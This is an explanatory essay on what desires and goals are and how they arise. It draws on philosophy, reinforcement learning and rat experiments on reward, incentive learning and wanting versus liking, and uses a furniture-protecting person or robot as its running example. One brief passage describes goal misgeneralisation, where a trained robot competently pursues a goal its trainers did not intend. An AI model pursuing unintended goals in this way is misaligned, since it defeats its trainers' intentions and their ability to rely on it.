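# Where goals and desires come from, and how they direct action and meet conflict

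## What a desire is, and how it differs from a goal, an intention and a habit

A desire, also called a want or motivation, is a lasting state that inclines an animal, person or machine to bring something about, keep it or avoid it. Philosophers use desires, together with beliefs, to explain why people act. Psychologists and neuroscientists study how desires form and drive behaviour, and computer scientists build artificial agents in which some component plays a similar role. Researchers in these fields do not always mean the same thing by "desire", and philosophers disagree about what a desire fundamentally is.

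Someone who wants not to damage the furniture lifts a chair instead of dragging it and puts a mat under a hot pan. On most days she does nothing about this desire, but she still has it, even while she is asleep. A household robot could behave in the same way. Whether it would then have the same desire depends on the theory of desire one accepts.

### The furniture desire and its neighbours

The want is a *standing desire* while it has no influence on what she thinks or does. It becomes an *active desire* (philosophers usually write "occurrent") when she sees the hot pan and the want begins to influence her thoughts or actions. A person can have an active desire without acting on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) describes someone who gets up and makes breakfast while thinking longingly of bed, so the desire to stay in bed is active throughout.

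Some philosophers accept only active desires as real and treat standing desires as a mere readiness to produce them. That makes it awkward to explain what people notice. Suppose the felt pad under a chair leg has come off, and someone spots it at once although her mind was on something else. The natural explanation is that she noticed because of a desire she already had. There is probably a limit, though, to how inactive a desire can be. *Reconsidering Some Dogmas about Desires* (Lauria and Deonna, 2017) introduces a volume in which Maria Alvarez points out that a glass can be fragile and never break, whereas nobody would say a person desired a holiday if they had never thought about one, looked forward to one or considered taking one.

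She may want the furniture whole for its own sake, because she is fond of it. The desire is then *final* ("intrinsic" in much of the literature). Or she may rent the flat and want her deposit back. In that case the desire is *instrumental*, and she would stop wanting the table whole if the landlord told her he was throwing it out. She can have both desires at once. A guest in somebody else's house may want to leave the table unscratched because she wants to be considerate, and leaving it unscratched is one way of being considerate rather than a means to it. The Stanford entry calls this a "realizer desire".

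Some desires aim to reach a state, such as owning a new pair of skates. The furniture desire aims to keep a state that already holds, which can also be described as avoiding one that does not. David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, wrote of "aversion or propensity" in a passage that *Hume's Theory of Motivation* quotes, which raises the question of whether aversion is a separate kind of state from desire. Olivier Massin, another contributor to the 2017 volume, thinks that wanting a thing is equivalent to being averse to its absence. Someone who wants to wear a hat cannot be indifferent to going without one, whereas someone who only likes cheesecake may not mind its absence.

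Desires to keep something seem to conflict with a principle, going back to Plato, that nobody can desire what they already have. She wants the table to be undamaged, and it already is. One solution is to add a date to the desire. She wants the table to be undamaged tonight and next year, which is not yet settled. Graham Oddie doubts the principle itself, since a politician who wanted to be president can surely still want it after winning. Either way, the two kinds of desire differ in practice. The desire for skates ends when the skates arrive, but the desire to keep the furniture undamaged has no such end and can be frustrated whenever she moves a chair.

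A *goal* is a state of affairs that the agent represents and is now planning towards. If she is clearing the living room for a party, her goal is an empty room by six o'clock. Her desire to preserve the furniture affects how she moves the chairs, but preserving them is not her goal that afternoon. On another day, when she plans how to protect the table from the sun, the same desire supplies the goal. Designers of belief-desire-intention agents, programs with separate components for these three states, make a related distinction. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) describes goals as attainable desires.

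An *intention* is a commitment to a course of action that the agent does not reconsider at every step. Someone who has decided to take the sofa out by the back door does not ask at each corner whether the front would have been better. Michael Bratman built a theory of planning on this feature. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) describes belief-desire-intention models as ones in which the agent selects intentions, in light of its beliefs, to satisfy its desires.

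A *habit* is a response that a situation triggers regardless of what the agent now thinks of the outcome. From outside, it can look exactly like acting on the desire to protect the furniture. We can tell them apart by seeing what she does when the facts change. If she moves to a house with a steel worktop, knows that no pan can mark it, and still reaches for the mat every evening, she is acting from habit. If she stops using mats and starts worrying about knives, she was probably using the mats out of desire too.

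Desires also affect choices in different ways. If she would accept a small scratch on the table to get the piano out before the van leaves, her desire not to scratch it has a *weight*, which is how much it counts against her other desires when she compares options. If she never considers an option that would scratch the table, her desire works as a *constraint*, which removes options before she compares them. For most people, the desire to protect furniture has a weight and isn't a constraint, since they would damage a wardrobe that blocked the door to get a child out of a burning room.

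### Beliefs, desires and direction of fit

She lifts the chair because she wants the furniture undamaged and believes that dragging would scratch it. The belief-desire account explains action in this way, by combining a desire with a belief. *Desire* (Pettit, 1998) summarizes the account as saying that an agent needs beliefs about how things are, what it can do and what would follow, as well as a desire to make things otherwise. The furniture example requires adding that the desire can also be to keep things as they are. Pettit stresses that this account identifies desire by its role alongside belief, without mentioning a feeling.

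The account goes back to Hume, who called reason the "slave of the passions". In Sinhababu's strict modern version, action requires only a desire and a belief about means to an end. Elizabeth Anscombe tied wanting to action even more directly when she wrote that the "primitive sign" of wanting is "trying to get". In the 1960s Donald Davidson argued that the belief and desire that explain an action must also have caused it. The woman might want to protect the table and believe that the mat will do so, yet put it down only because she likes the colour. In that case, she had a reason to protect the table but did not act on it.

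Because what a person does depends on her beliefs as well as her desires, no list of actions can define the furniture desire. If she comes to believe that every chair in the house has soft feet, she will start dragging chairs, and if she comes to believe that the mat conducts heat, she will stop using it, but her desire will be the same. This dependence on belief is much of what makes desires useful for prediction, and it also makes a desire hard to infer from a single act.

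John McDowell and T. M. Scanlon hold that judging something good or obligatory can move a person to act without any prior desire. A guest who doesn't care about the table may still lift the chair because she thinks she owes it to her host. Followers of Hume reply that she must at least want to do what she owes. Law's *The Irrelevance of Direction of Fit* describes the Humean position as the view that no belief can move a person to act without a separate desire.

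The best-known defence of the Humean side rests on *direction of fit*, an idea that philosophers trace to Anscombe. Beliefs are supposed to fit the world, whereas the world is supposed to fit desires. If an inventory lists a scratch on a smooth table, the inventory needs correcting, but if someone orders a scratched table to be sanded down, the table needs work. *The Humean Theory of Motivation* (Smith, 1987) restates this metaphor as a claim about how beliefs and desires behave. When a person sees that the table is scratched, her belief that it is smooth tends to disappear, but her desire that it be smooth tends to survive and to dispose her to do something about it. Smith argues that having a reason that moves one to act involves having a goal, that a goal is something the world has to fit, and that only desires stand in that relation to the world.

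Philosophers use the word "besire" for a single state that would both describe the world and motivate action. Smith's argument implies that besires are incoherent. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare object that this argument treats two different contents as one. The belief that racism is wrong brings a desire that there be less racism, not a desire that racism stop being wrong, so the two directions of fit concern different things. According to the notes, all that remains of Smith's case is an appeal to simplicity, since besires would explain nothing that ordinary beliefs and desires leave unexplained.

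Carruthers raises a different objection in *Pleasure and Desire*, arguing that desires represent how valuable an option is, and can do so correctly or incorrectly, much as beliefs can. In his view, the states directed at changing the world are the intentions that decisions produce, together with an automatic urge to move that accompanies desire. There is no agreed account of what the direction-of-fit metaphor literally means. Smith's version has the advantage that it can be tested on artificial agents, by showing an agent a mismatch between its states and the world and observing which states change.

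### Reward, value function and world model

*Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) applies the philosophical terms directly to machines. It uses "belief" for anything in the system that represents how the world is, and "desire" for anything that represents a state to be achieved or ranks several such states. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from the results of its own behaviour, mostly use other terms, none of which is simply a synonym for desire.

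*Reward* is the signal that a learning process uses to strengthen or weaken behaviour. An engineer training a robot might subtract points whenever a camera detects a new scratch on the furniture, which would make the behaviour that led to the scratch less likely. This doesn't mean the robot wants points. In *AI alignment and human reward*, Butlin (2021) separates desire from reward even in people, who have desires and preferences and, if they learn by reinforcement, reward functions as well. The robot may also end up pursuing a different goal from the one the engineer intended. After training in a showroom full of wooden furniture, it might skilfully protect wood in its new home but set hot pans down on plastic. Researchers call it *goal misgeneralisation* when a trained agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the one its trainers intended.

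A *value function* is a learned estimate of how much reward will follow from a situation or a plan. As the robot carries a hot pan towards a bare table, the estimate falls, even though there has been no damage or penalty yet. The estimate is a forecast and can be mistaken, so by direction of fit it looks more like a belief than a desire. But if a robot always takes the option with the highest estimate, the estimate guides its choices as one would expect a desire to.

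A *world model* is the agent's learned picture of how things are and what would follow from its actions, for example that the pan is hot, that heat marks varnish, and that a mat keeps the heat off. It plays the role of belief. A robot without one can still learn to avoid scratches by learning the right move for each familiar situation, but it can't try out a plan before carrying it out. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin treats this as a difference in kind of agency. He argues that artificial reinforcement learners already satisfy plausible conditions for minimal agency, and that those that search ahead with a model of their surroundings may reasonably count as acting for reasons.

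### Five theories of desire

A desire usually has several effects. A person who wants tea tends to make some, likes the thought of it, keeps thinking about it and finds it a good idea. Most theories define desire by one of these effects and treat the others as common accompaniments.

The most widely held theories define desire by its connection to action. In the simplest version, to desire something is to be disposed to act so as to bring it about. But a woman who stutters is disposed to act so as to stutter, even though she does not want to. Smith and others therefore define desiring something as being disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring it about. A major strength of this definition is that it explains what connects very different actions. Lifting a chair, fetching a mat and asking a neighbour to take the other end of the sofa have little in common except that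 the person doing them believes each will spare the furniture.

Dennis Stampe found a counterexample to the improved version. A tennis player believes that serving in a certain way will make him double fault (miss both serves and lose the point), and he is so nervous that he serves that way. His belief disposes him to do it, but he has no desire to double fault. Ruth Millikan and David Papineau respond by appealing to function. In their view, a desire has the function of bringing about its own satisfaction, whereas the player's belief does not have the function of causing double faults.

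A person can apparently have desires that no action could serve, such as wanting pi to be a rational number (a ratio of two whole numbers) or wanting never to have been born. Defenders of the action theory either reclassify these as wishes or insist that the dispositions to act exist but that sensible people do not act on them. Reclassifying seems the better reply, and it loses little when the aim is to predict conduct, because knowing that someone wishes pi were rational helps predict almost nothing they do.

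A robot without feelings could have the furniture desire on this theory if it had the right dispositions and something that works as belief. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, argue that even a simple reinforcement learner could qualify on some theories of this type. Their main case is the language agent, a program that combines a language model with stored memories and plans. One such agent, in a simulated town called Smallville, started with the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It invited every resident, asked what activities they would like, and worked the answers into its plans. Like the woman who stutters, a robot whose bumper merely halts it on contact with a table leg would not qualify, because its halting does not depend on any belief about furniture.

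Warren Quinn's example of the radio man has persuaded many philosophers that a disposition to act is not enough for desire. Quinn imagined being disposed to turn on any radio he saw turned off, though not in order to hear music or news, and without enjoying it or seeing anything good in it. Smithies argues in *A Hedonic Theory of Desire* that the radio man doesn't want to turn on radios, because he takes no pleasure in the thought of doing so. On the pleasure theory, to desire something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be so and displeasure when it seems not to be. Smithies prefers to speak of pleasure in *imagining* it, because some desires vanish as soon as a person believes they will come true. Galen Strawson describes the opposite case, the Weather Watchers, who are intelligent creatures rooted to the ground and incapable of any behaviour, but who care a great deal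 whether the sun shines. If they have desires, a disposition to act is not necessary for desire either.

The standing objection to explaining desire in terms of pleasure is that pleasure seems to be an effect of getting what one wants, and an effect cannot be the same thing as its cause. Some desires also come without pleasure. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini find it conceivable that an agent could have moral desires that move it to act out of duty alone. A removal man who takes care of strangers' wardrobes purely out of duty seems to want them undamaged as much as anyone does. Smithies answers an easier version of this problem, in which a man wants to walk a long way in the heat because there is beer at the end. He says the man's pleasure in the walk is instrumental, as is his desire for it.

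If pleasure has to be felt, a robot without feelings cannot have the furniture desire. In his version of the theory, Carruthers defines a desire as a representation of an action or outcome with pleasure built into it. He takes pleasure to represent adaptive value and allows that it can be unconscious, as with the signals about sugar and fat that the gut sends to the brain. On this view, a robot's lack of feelings would not by itself rule out the desire, but whether a machine could have a counterpart of such signals is a further question.

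According to the third family of theories, to desire something is to believe it good, or for it to appear good. The main argument for the belief version is that people often seem to do things just because they judge them good. David Lewis objected that a rational agent revises beliefs and desires by different rules when new information comes in, and that equating the strength of a desire with a degree of belief in goodness leads to inconsistency within standard decision theory. Stampe and Oddie avoid this problem by comparing desire to perception, so that a thing can appear good to someone who does not believe it is good.

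The view that to desire something is to see it as good faces counterexamples in both directions. Lauria describes an Othello so depressed that he no longer desires Desdemona's well-being, though he still sees it as good. Sabine Döring and Bahadir Eker note that a person can want to tell a joke while fully aware that telling it would be bad. Rats plainly want to get away from cats, but they do not seem to represent anything as good.

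The robot raises the same problem as the rats. Its value function gives a low score to the plan of putting a hot pan on bare wood. One could say that the plan therefore appears bad to the robot, but one could equally say that the score forecasts reward and represents neither good nor bad. The theory implies that a robot without feelings has the desire about the furniture only on the first, more generous reading. On Friedrich's variant, in which desiring involves a feeling of need, the robot has no such desire.

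In Scanlon's sense, a person desires something if the thought of it keeps coming back to her in a favourable light and draws her attention to what seems to count in its favour. This captures how insistent wanting can be, as when a hot pan interrupts a conversation. Scanlon offered it only as a sufficient condition, best suited to active desires. For standing desires, it has to become a disposition to have one's attention drawn in this way. It looks too narrow as a full theory. A football supporter who wants her team to win pays attention to the score, to people discussing the match and to chances of hearing more about it, and none of these is a reason for the team to win. Selecting what to attend to does not require feeling, and the agents in Smallville already consult their goals when deciding whether a new observation deserves attention. So a robot could meet most of Scanlon's condition.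 The doubtful part is the "favourable light", because the robot would have to see considerations as reasons.

The last family of theories starts from the brain instead of from examples. Timothy Schroeder argues that the reward system, which releases the chemical messenger dopamine, is the common cause of the action, the pleasure and part of the attention that go with desire, and that its basic function is to drive learning. On his view, to desire something is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning. Carolyn Morillo had identified the activity of the same system with pleasure, but rats deprived of it can apparently still enjoy tastes, which favours Schroeder's reading. His theory also accounts well for the effects of mood. A parent who is sleepy or low does less for a child than usual without caring about the child any less, and a theory that equates desire with its visible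 effects cannot easily explain this.

One counterexample to Schroeder's definition of desire is a creature that can neither move nor feel, but can represent sunny days and learn in the right way. By his definition, this creature may desire sunshine. Critics find this absurd, and his defenders have to answer that ordinary ideas about desire do not settle what desire is, just as ordinary ideas about water did not settle its chemistry.

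On this theory, a robot without feelings could also have the desire about the furniture, provided that its representations of damage drive its learning. It is less clear whether a robot that stopped learning when it left the factory could have that desire. The original theory identifies desire with the reward system's treating something as a reward when it is received. *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (Pober, 2024) instead identifies desire with the system's prediction that something will be rewarding. On Pober's version, a robot that still predicts but no longer learns seems more likely to count as having desires, because a prediction can outlast the learning that produced it.

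On holistic theories, an agent has a desire if it has enough of the features associated with desire, rather than a single essential one. The furniture robot would have the dispositions to act, much of the attention and perhaps the learning, but not the pleasure. Eric Schwitzgebel treats beings with an incomplete profile of this kind as borderline believers, and one could similarly treat the robot as a borderline desirer. Patrick Butlin raises a more basic doubt about language agents. In the abstract of *The agency in language agents* on PhilPeople, he points out that they choose what to do by querying a language model, so it is not obvious that they are agents at all. He is more confident about reinforcement learners, which Butlin (2022), *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, counts as agents because their training is sensitive to what their outputs are good for, unlike training that only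 matches outputs to given examples.

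## How desires arise in animals and people

A newborn wants milk and warmth but doesn't care what happens to the table. Whichever theory of desire is right, a person who wants the table undamaged must have acquired that desire later. It might serve some bodily need, or her parents might have scolded her for scratches. She might have found out what a ruined table is like to live with, or picked up the desire from somebody else. Knowing how she acquired it helps predict her behavior, because two people who are equally careful today may behave very differently once the scolding stops or the table loses its value.

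### Bodily needs

Babies feel hunger and cold without being taught. Physiologists explain such drives by *homeostasis*, the regulation that keeps temperature, blood sugar and similar variables within narrow bounds. In the classical models, a departure from the right level triggers a corrective response such as eating. These models don't explain how an animal learns a new way to get food, such as pressing a lever. Reinforcement learning explains how animals learn to get rewards, but not what makes something rewarding.

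Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, join the two by defining reward as the reduction of a need. Each bodily variable has a set point, and the animal's *drive*, D, is the distance between its present state and that set point. If H is the present state and K is the effect of whatever the animal obtains, then

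reward = D(H) − D(H + K).

Suppose a person's temperature is 2 degrees too low and a blanket raises it by 1.5 degrees. Her drive falls from 2 to 0.5, so the blanket is worth 1.5. If her temperature had been right to begin with, the same blanket would have made her 1.5 degrees too hot and been worth −1.5.

In this simple version, every degree counts equally. In the general version, Keramati and Gutkin raise each deviation to a power *n*, add up the results and take the *m*-th root, with *n* greater than *m* and *m* greater than 1. If *n* is 4 and *m* is 2, the drive from a single need is the square of the deviation. Going from three units short to two is then worth 9 − 4 = 5, while the last unit is worth only 1. This fits the finding that hungrier rats work harder for food. The formula also means that a severe need lowers the value of satisfying a different one, a simple form of competition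 between drives.

Keramati and Gutkin prove that the behaviour that collects the most reward also keeps the body closest to its set points over time, as long as the animal discounts later rewards. Without discounting, the rewards along any path add up to the drive at the start minus the drive at the end, so an animal that nearly starved before eating would collect as much reward as one that ate at once.

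The model also covers action taken before any need arises. In one experiment the model simulates, experimenters injected animals with alcohol every day after a distinctive cue. On the first day the alcohol lowered the animals' body temperature, but over eight days the drop gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the experimenters presented the cue without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm up in advance.

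Animals can't wait for digestion to find out whether a drink has helped, so in Keramati and Gutkin's model, reward depends on an estimate of the drink's benefit, based on taste and smell. Thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to the mouth, but not one that delivered the same amount straight to the stomach. The total amount of water, regardless of route, still determined when they stopped drinking. The estimate can be wrong, and Keramati and Gutkin suggest that this is why animals seek out saccharin, which tastes sweet but has no calories.

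The body does not monitor the condition of furniture, so bodily needs cannot directly produce the desire to keep it unscratched. They could produce an instrumental version of that desire, as when someone looks after her only chair because it keeps her off a cold stone floor. But the mathematics does not require a bodily variable. An engineer could give a robot a set point of zero scratches, and the robot would stay at its set point as long as there were none. This suits a desire to keep something as it is, though the details would need work. With the squared drive above, the first scratch would add 1 to the drive and the tenth would add 19, whereas most people mind the first scratch on a new table much more than the tenth.

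### Learning from reward

Parents who scold a child for scratching the table give her a reason to avoid scratches that has nothing to do with her body's set points. The usual model of this kind of learning is built on the *reward prediction error*, the difference between what the learner expected and what happened. Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, gives the standard formula, which in words is

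prediction error = reward + discount × next value − present value.

The values are estimates of the reward still to come, and the discount is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. After each experience, the learner multiplies the error by a *learning rate* and adds the result to the present value.

Suppose a scolding worth −1 follows every scratch, no other reward or punishment comes afterwards (so the next value is 0), and the learning rate is 0.5. The child initially values scratching at 0.

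| | Value before | Prediction error | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|
| First scratch | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Second scratch | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.75 |
| Third scratch | −0.75 | −0.25 | −0.875 |

The value approaches −1, and she learns less from each scolding because she increasingly expects it. She also learns about earlier steps, because the error at each step includes the discounted value of the next. If dragging a chair always leads to a scratch, and the discount is 0.9, the next time she drags one the error for dragging is 0.9 × −0.875, or about −0.79. The value of dragging falls from 0 to about −0.39, although nobody has ever scolded her for dragging. Shard theory, an account of how trained agents acquire values, and Steven Byrnes's model of motivation in the brain both start from this general kind of learning.

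So far, the child has learned only to expect a scolding. If her parents scold her only when they are at home, she can learn one value for scratching when they are there and another for when they are away. If they stop scolding altogether, the value of scratching will rise back towards zero, but only if she keeps scratching things. A child who has become careful never scratches anything, so she doesn't find out that the scolding has stopped. She may still be lifting chairs as an adult, long after anyone would have objected, and look exactly like someone who cares about furniture for its own sake.

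### Learning what an outcome is worth

A value attached to dragging chairs doesn't include the reason dragging is bad. Anthony Dickinson and his colleagues found a way to test whether an animal has this kind of information. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes the first such experiment, which Adams and Dickinson published in 1981. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar pellets. The experimenters then paired eating the pellets with injections of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill, until the rats ate fewer pellets. A comparison group received the pellets and the injections at separate times. Both groups then got the lever back, but pressing it no longer delivered anything.

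The rats that had become ill after eating the pellets pressed less than the others. No pellets arrived during the test, so these rats could not have learned from pressing the lever that it now had a bad result. They must have combined their knowledge that pressing produced pellets with the new, lower value of pellets. After very long training, however, rats press at about the same rate whether or not the outcome has lost its value, and by that test their pressing has become a habit.

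Later experiments showed that even well-informed rats can fail to adjust. In *Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst*, Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson (1992) gave 32 rats a flavoured drink before any training. Half tried it while thirsty and half after unlimited access to water. All the rats then learned, while thirsty, to press a lever for the drink. The experimenters next gave half of each group unlimited water and tested every rat for thirty minutes on a lever that delivered nothing.

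Among the rats that were no longer thirsty, those that had previously tried the drink when they weren't thirsty made 40% as many presses as in their last training session, while those that had only ever had it while thirsty made 107%. The two groups that were still thirsty made 66% and 53%. There were only eight rats in each group, and the one reliable difference was between the 40% group and the other three taken together. Even so, the absence of thirst had no detectable effect on pressing unless the rat had already found out what the drink was like without it. Dickinson and his colleagues call this process *incentive learning*.

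In a second experiment, 24 rats learned to press a lever for one drink and pull a chain for another. Each had tried one of the drinks while thirsty and the other while not thirsty. Once the rats had drunk enough water, they cut back more on the action that had earned the drink they had tried when not thirsty. So the effect depended on what each action produced and was not a general loss of energy. Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues replicated the basic result with hungry rats and food pellets in *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*.

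The closest parallel to the furniture desire is a 1979 study by Hendersen and Graham, which Lopez and colleagues summarize. Rats learned to avoid a heat lamp in a hot room. In a cold room, where the lamp should have been welcome, they kept avoiding it unless they had already experienced it in the cold.

Robert Rescorla's results seemed to contradict this. After a food was paired with illness just once, his rats performed the action that had earned it less often, even though they hadn't tasted the food again. Balleine and colleagues think the result depends on how close the action is to the reward. They trained 16 rats to perform two actions in sequence for sugar water, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever. Half became ill immediately after a session with the sugar water, and half became ill six hours later, too late to connect the two. The rats that had become ill immediately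 then did less of the second action than the others, but just as much of the first. In a further experiment, tasting the sugar water again reduced the first action as well. It seems that a change in a reward's value can directly affect the last action before it, whereas earlier actions depend on what the animal remembers the reward being like.

If people work in a similar way, someone who has always lived with battered furniture might know that her new table is valuable and still slide plates across it, until she scratches it and finds out how much she minds. But people, unlike rats, can also be moved by description. A friend can tell her what it was like to ruin a table, though these experiments don't show how far such a description can replace the experience.

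### Wanting and liking

The rats in the lever experiments had to taste a reward again before its new value affected what they did to get it, but an experiment on salt found a desire that reversed without any new tasting. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, ran a tube into the mouth of each of 12 rats and trained them with three levers. One lever came out of the wall just before a squirt of sugar solution, and another just before a squirt of salt solution about three times as concentrated as seawater. The third predicted neither. The rats never had to press anything. They soon approached and nibbled the sugar lever, but turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

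After at least fifty pairings, the experimenters injected the rats with drugs that imitate the body's response to a severe shortage of sodium, a state the rats had never been in, and the next day presented the levers without any solution. The rats approached the salt lever the first time it appeared, sniffed and nibbled it, and pushed it down over 1,000% more than on any previous day. Their behaviour towards the other two levers did not change. Once their sodium levels returned to normal, the salt lever lost most of its attraction.

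Robinson and Berridge measured two things that everyday talk about desire treats as one. *Wanting*, in their technical sense, is the pull of a reward or a cue for it, which rats show by approaching and nibbling. *Liking* is pleasure in the reward itself, which rats show by sticking out their tongues at tastes they enjoy; they gape at tastes that disgust them. When the sodium-deprived rats later received the salt solution, they made about forty times as many signs of liking as before and fewer than half as many signs of disgust. They also drank 20.67 ml of a milder salt solution overnight, compared with 2.67 ml in their normal state.

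This is hard to explain with prediction errors alone. Fifty unpleasant squirts should have given the salt lever a strongly negative value, which could rise only gradually as the rat discovered that salt now tasted good. In the model that Robinson and Berridge prefer, the animal adjusts the learned value immediately by adding the logarithm of a number, kappa, that reflects its bodily state. If the rat is in the same state as during training, kappa is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the value doesn't change. In a state of strong need, kappa is large, and adding its logarithm can turn a negative value positive.

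The experiment can show only so much about desire in general. Rats inherit an appetite for salt that shortage switches on, and there is no reason to expect every learned aversion to reverse as easily. Robinson and Berridge also accept that earlier experience with the sugar lever may have helped the rats find a piece of metal attractive. Wanting and liking also rose together in this experiment, so the evidence for separating them has to come from other research. Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, based their case for the separation on a review of the literature and on rats that had lost most of their dopamine. They concluded that dopamine supports wanting but is not responsible for pleasure or for learning about reward.

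Many neuroscientists instead think that dopamine neurons report prediction errors. Whichever view is right, recordings show that bodily need affects these neurons' activity. In *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019), the taste of salt pushed rats' dopamine activity below baseline under normal conditions. After sodium depletion, the same taste produced larger peaks than sugar did. This is consistent with Keramati and Gutkin's definition of reward, because salt reduces a need only when the rats lack sodium. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) applies their theory to this kind of response.

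Unlike the lever-pressing rats, these rats did not need to taste the reward first. Robinson and Berridge point out that in earlier studies, rats newly short of salt did not work for it until they had tasted it in that state. They think the difference comes from having a distinctive cue, which a bodily state can make attractive directly. An action the rat must choose for its results depends more on its memory of how good those results were. This agrees with the finding that illness immediately affected the last action before the sugar water but not the one before it.

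The desire to polish furniture is unlikely to come from a sudden bodily need, because people have no inherited appetite for smooth varnish. The distinction between wanting and liking still applies, since a collector might feel compelled to polish a table every day without enjoying the polishing or the shine.

### Means that become ends, and other people's desires

John Stuart Mill observed that people first want money for what it will buy and often end up wanting it for itself. In the 1930s, the psychologist Gordon Allport used the term *functional autonomy* for motives that persist after their original purpose is gone. A tenant might at first protect her landlord's table to get her deposit back and, ten years later, be upset by a scratch on it even though the landlord has already returned the money.

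This could begin with prediction errors, which pass value back from an outcome to the steps that lead to it. In an experiment that Gershman summarizes, Cushman and Morris (2015) gave people a three-step decision problem. Participants tended to pursue a goal efficiently if it had been rewarded in the past, even when this made their overall strategy worse. They seemed to plan how to reach the goal but choose the goal itself out of something like habit. This is not yet a lasting final desire, because the goal's value came from recent rewards and could presumably fade without them. Gershman adds that his own theory of goal selection might explain the same behaviour.

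To tell whether the tenant is acting from habit, it helps to see what she does when the facts change. Suppose she knows that her deposit is no longer at stake, but still buys a blind when she notices the sun fading the wood. She is finding new ways to protect the wood even though doing so no longer helps her keep the deposit.

People also adopt desires that they didn't learn from their own rewards. A child who sees her grandmother wipe the table every evening, or learns that her great-grandfather built it, may be careful with it from then on without ever having scratched anything. The psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan distinguish two ways of adopting a rule. In *introjection*, a person follows it to avoid guilt or win approval, and in *identification* she accepts its point as her own. The scolding example fits introjection better. A girl who has introjected her grandmother's rule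 may relax once she no longer feels that anyone would disapprove, whereas one who has identified with it should start looking after other tables too. A follower of Hume would say that even the second girl must already have had some desire that made the story about her great-grandfather matter to her, perhaps a desire to honour her family. That is plausible in this case, but it doesn't explain where the earlier desire came from.

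### Motives that need no expected reward

Aaron Sloman, a philosopher who worked on artificial intelligence, thought that most theories of motivation wrongly assume an agent must expect some benefit from whatever it wants. In *Architecture-Based Motivation vs Reward-Based Motivation* (2009), he describes a simple machine as a counterexample. Its perceptual system forms descriptions of what is happening around it and stores them as recent beliefs. Every so often, a second mechanism picks one of these descriptions, perhaps alters a detail, and copies it into a store of desires. A third mechanism selects one of these desires as a goal, finds a plan that would make the description true, and starts it.

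If the machine sees somebody lift a chair, it may come to want to lift a chair. It doesn't estimate whether lifting chairs would be pleasant or useful, and it has no reward signal for doing so. Sloman compares this to a reflex. A person blinks when something flies towards her eye without working out that blinking protects it, and a mechanism can likewise produce a motive without representing what the motive is good for. A small change to the design would produce the furniture desire. If the second mechanism copied states as well as events, the machine could see a smooth table and come to want the table to be smooth.

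Sloman accepts that evolution could have selected such a mechanism for its benefits. Young animals that repeat what they see would learn skills that later help them to survive. But natural selection isn't a signal that the animal receives, and the animal need not expect any of the benefits. The objection that reward must have shaped the mechanism therefore explains why it exists, but doesn't refute his claim about how it works.

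The reply is stronger if reward shapes the mechanism during the animal's own life. Suppose the animal copies motives more often when the copied motives lead to praise. Rewards would then affect which motives it tends to form, and someone who knew its history of rewards could partly predict them. Sloman's claim would still be true, because each new motive could arise without any forecast of reward, but it would matter less for prediction.

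Defining the achievement of any goal as rewarding cannot explain why an agent chose a particular goal, because that reward exists only because the agent has the goal. Gershman does something similar in his mathematics, where the agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching whatever goal it has chosen. Sloman's argument therefore still proves that motives without expected reward are possible. But it doesn't show how many human motives arise this way, and the machine he describes is much simpler than a child.

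### Agents that set their own goals

Gershman asks how an agent that can choose its own goals should choose them. If it went only by value, it would keep picking the nearest goal it knew how to reach. He proposes that it should go by *expected prediction error*, the discounted sum of the prediction errors it can expect on the way to a goal. Most of the terms in that sum cancel, which leaves

expected prediction error = true value − estimated value.

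Suppose someone estimates the value of trying to get a wardrobe downstairs without marking the wall at 0.3, but the true value, given her abilities, is 0.7. The goal scores 0.4, the difference between the two, and attracts her. Once she has mastered it and her estimate has risen to 0.7, the goal scores 0 and she moves on to something else.

Children's play offers some support. In experiments by Chu and Schulz, four- and five-year-olds entered a room with pencils fixed to the wall, some within easy reach and some that they had to jump for. Most took an easy one when an adult told them to fetch a pencil, but they tended to jump when the adult suggested making a game of it. Children sent to fetch stickers from the end of a spiral marked on the floor walked straight across it, but most of those told to play followed the spiral. Gershman interprets these results to mean that children who are free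 to choose prefer goals that teach them something about what they can do. The children may also have jumped just because it was fun, and the experiments don't separate the two explanations.

The theory does not easily explain the furniture desire. An agent that already knows how to keep a table smooth would gain nothing, by this measure, from adopting that as its goal. Gershman also considers a mixture of value and expected prediction error, in which a mastered goal keeps part of its attraction. A desire to preserve something would need a mixture of that kind. The agent also cannot look up the true value of a goal, because it has only its own estimate. It would need some way to anticipate where that estimate is too low. Gershman says the framework is not yet a practical algorithm.

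Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, start from the problem that an agent cannot use its values to choose its goals if its goals determine those values. Adding higher-order preferences to choose the goals only raises the question of where those preferences come from. They define a goal as a ranking of possible courses of experience (strictly, of probability distributions over them), and call each group of courses that the goal ranks equally a *telic state*. For someone who only wants the living room empty by six, every way of moving the sofa that finishes in time belongs to one telic state. If she also wants the sofa undamaged, that state splits into the ways that damage it and the ways that don't.

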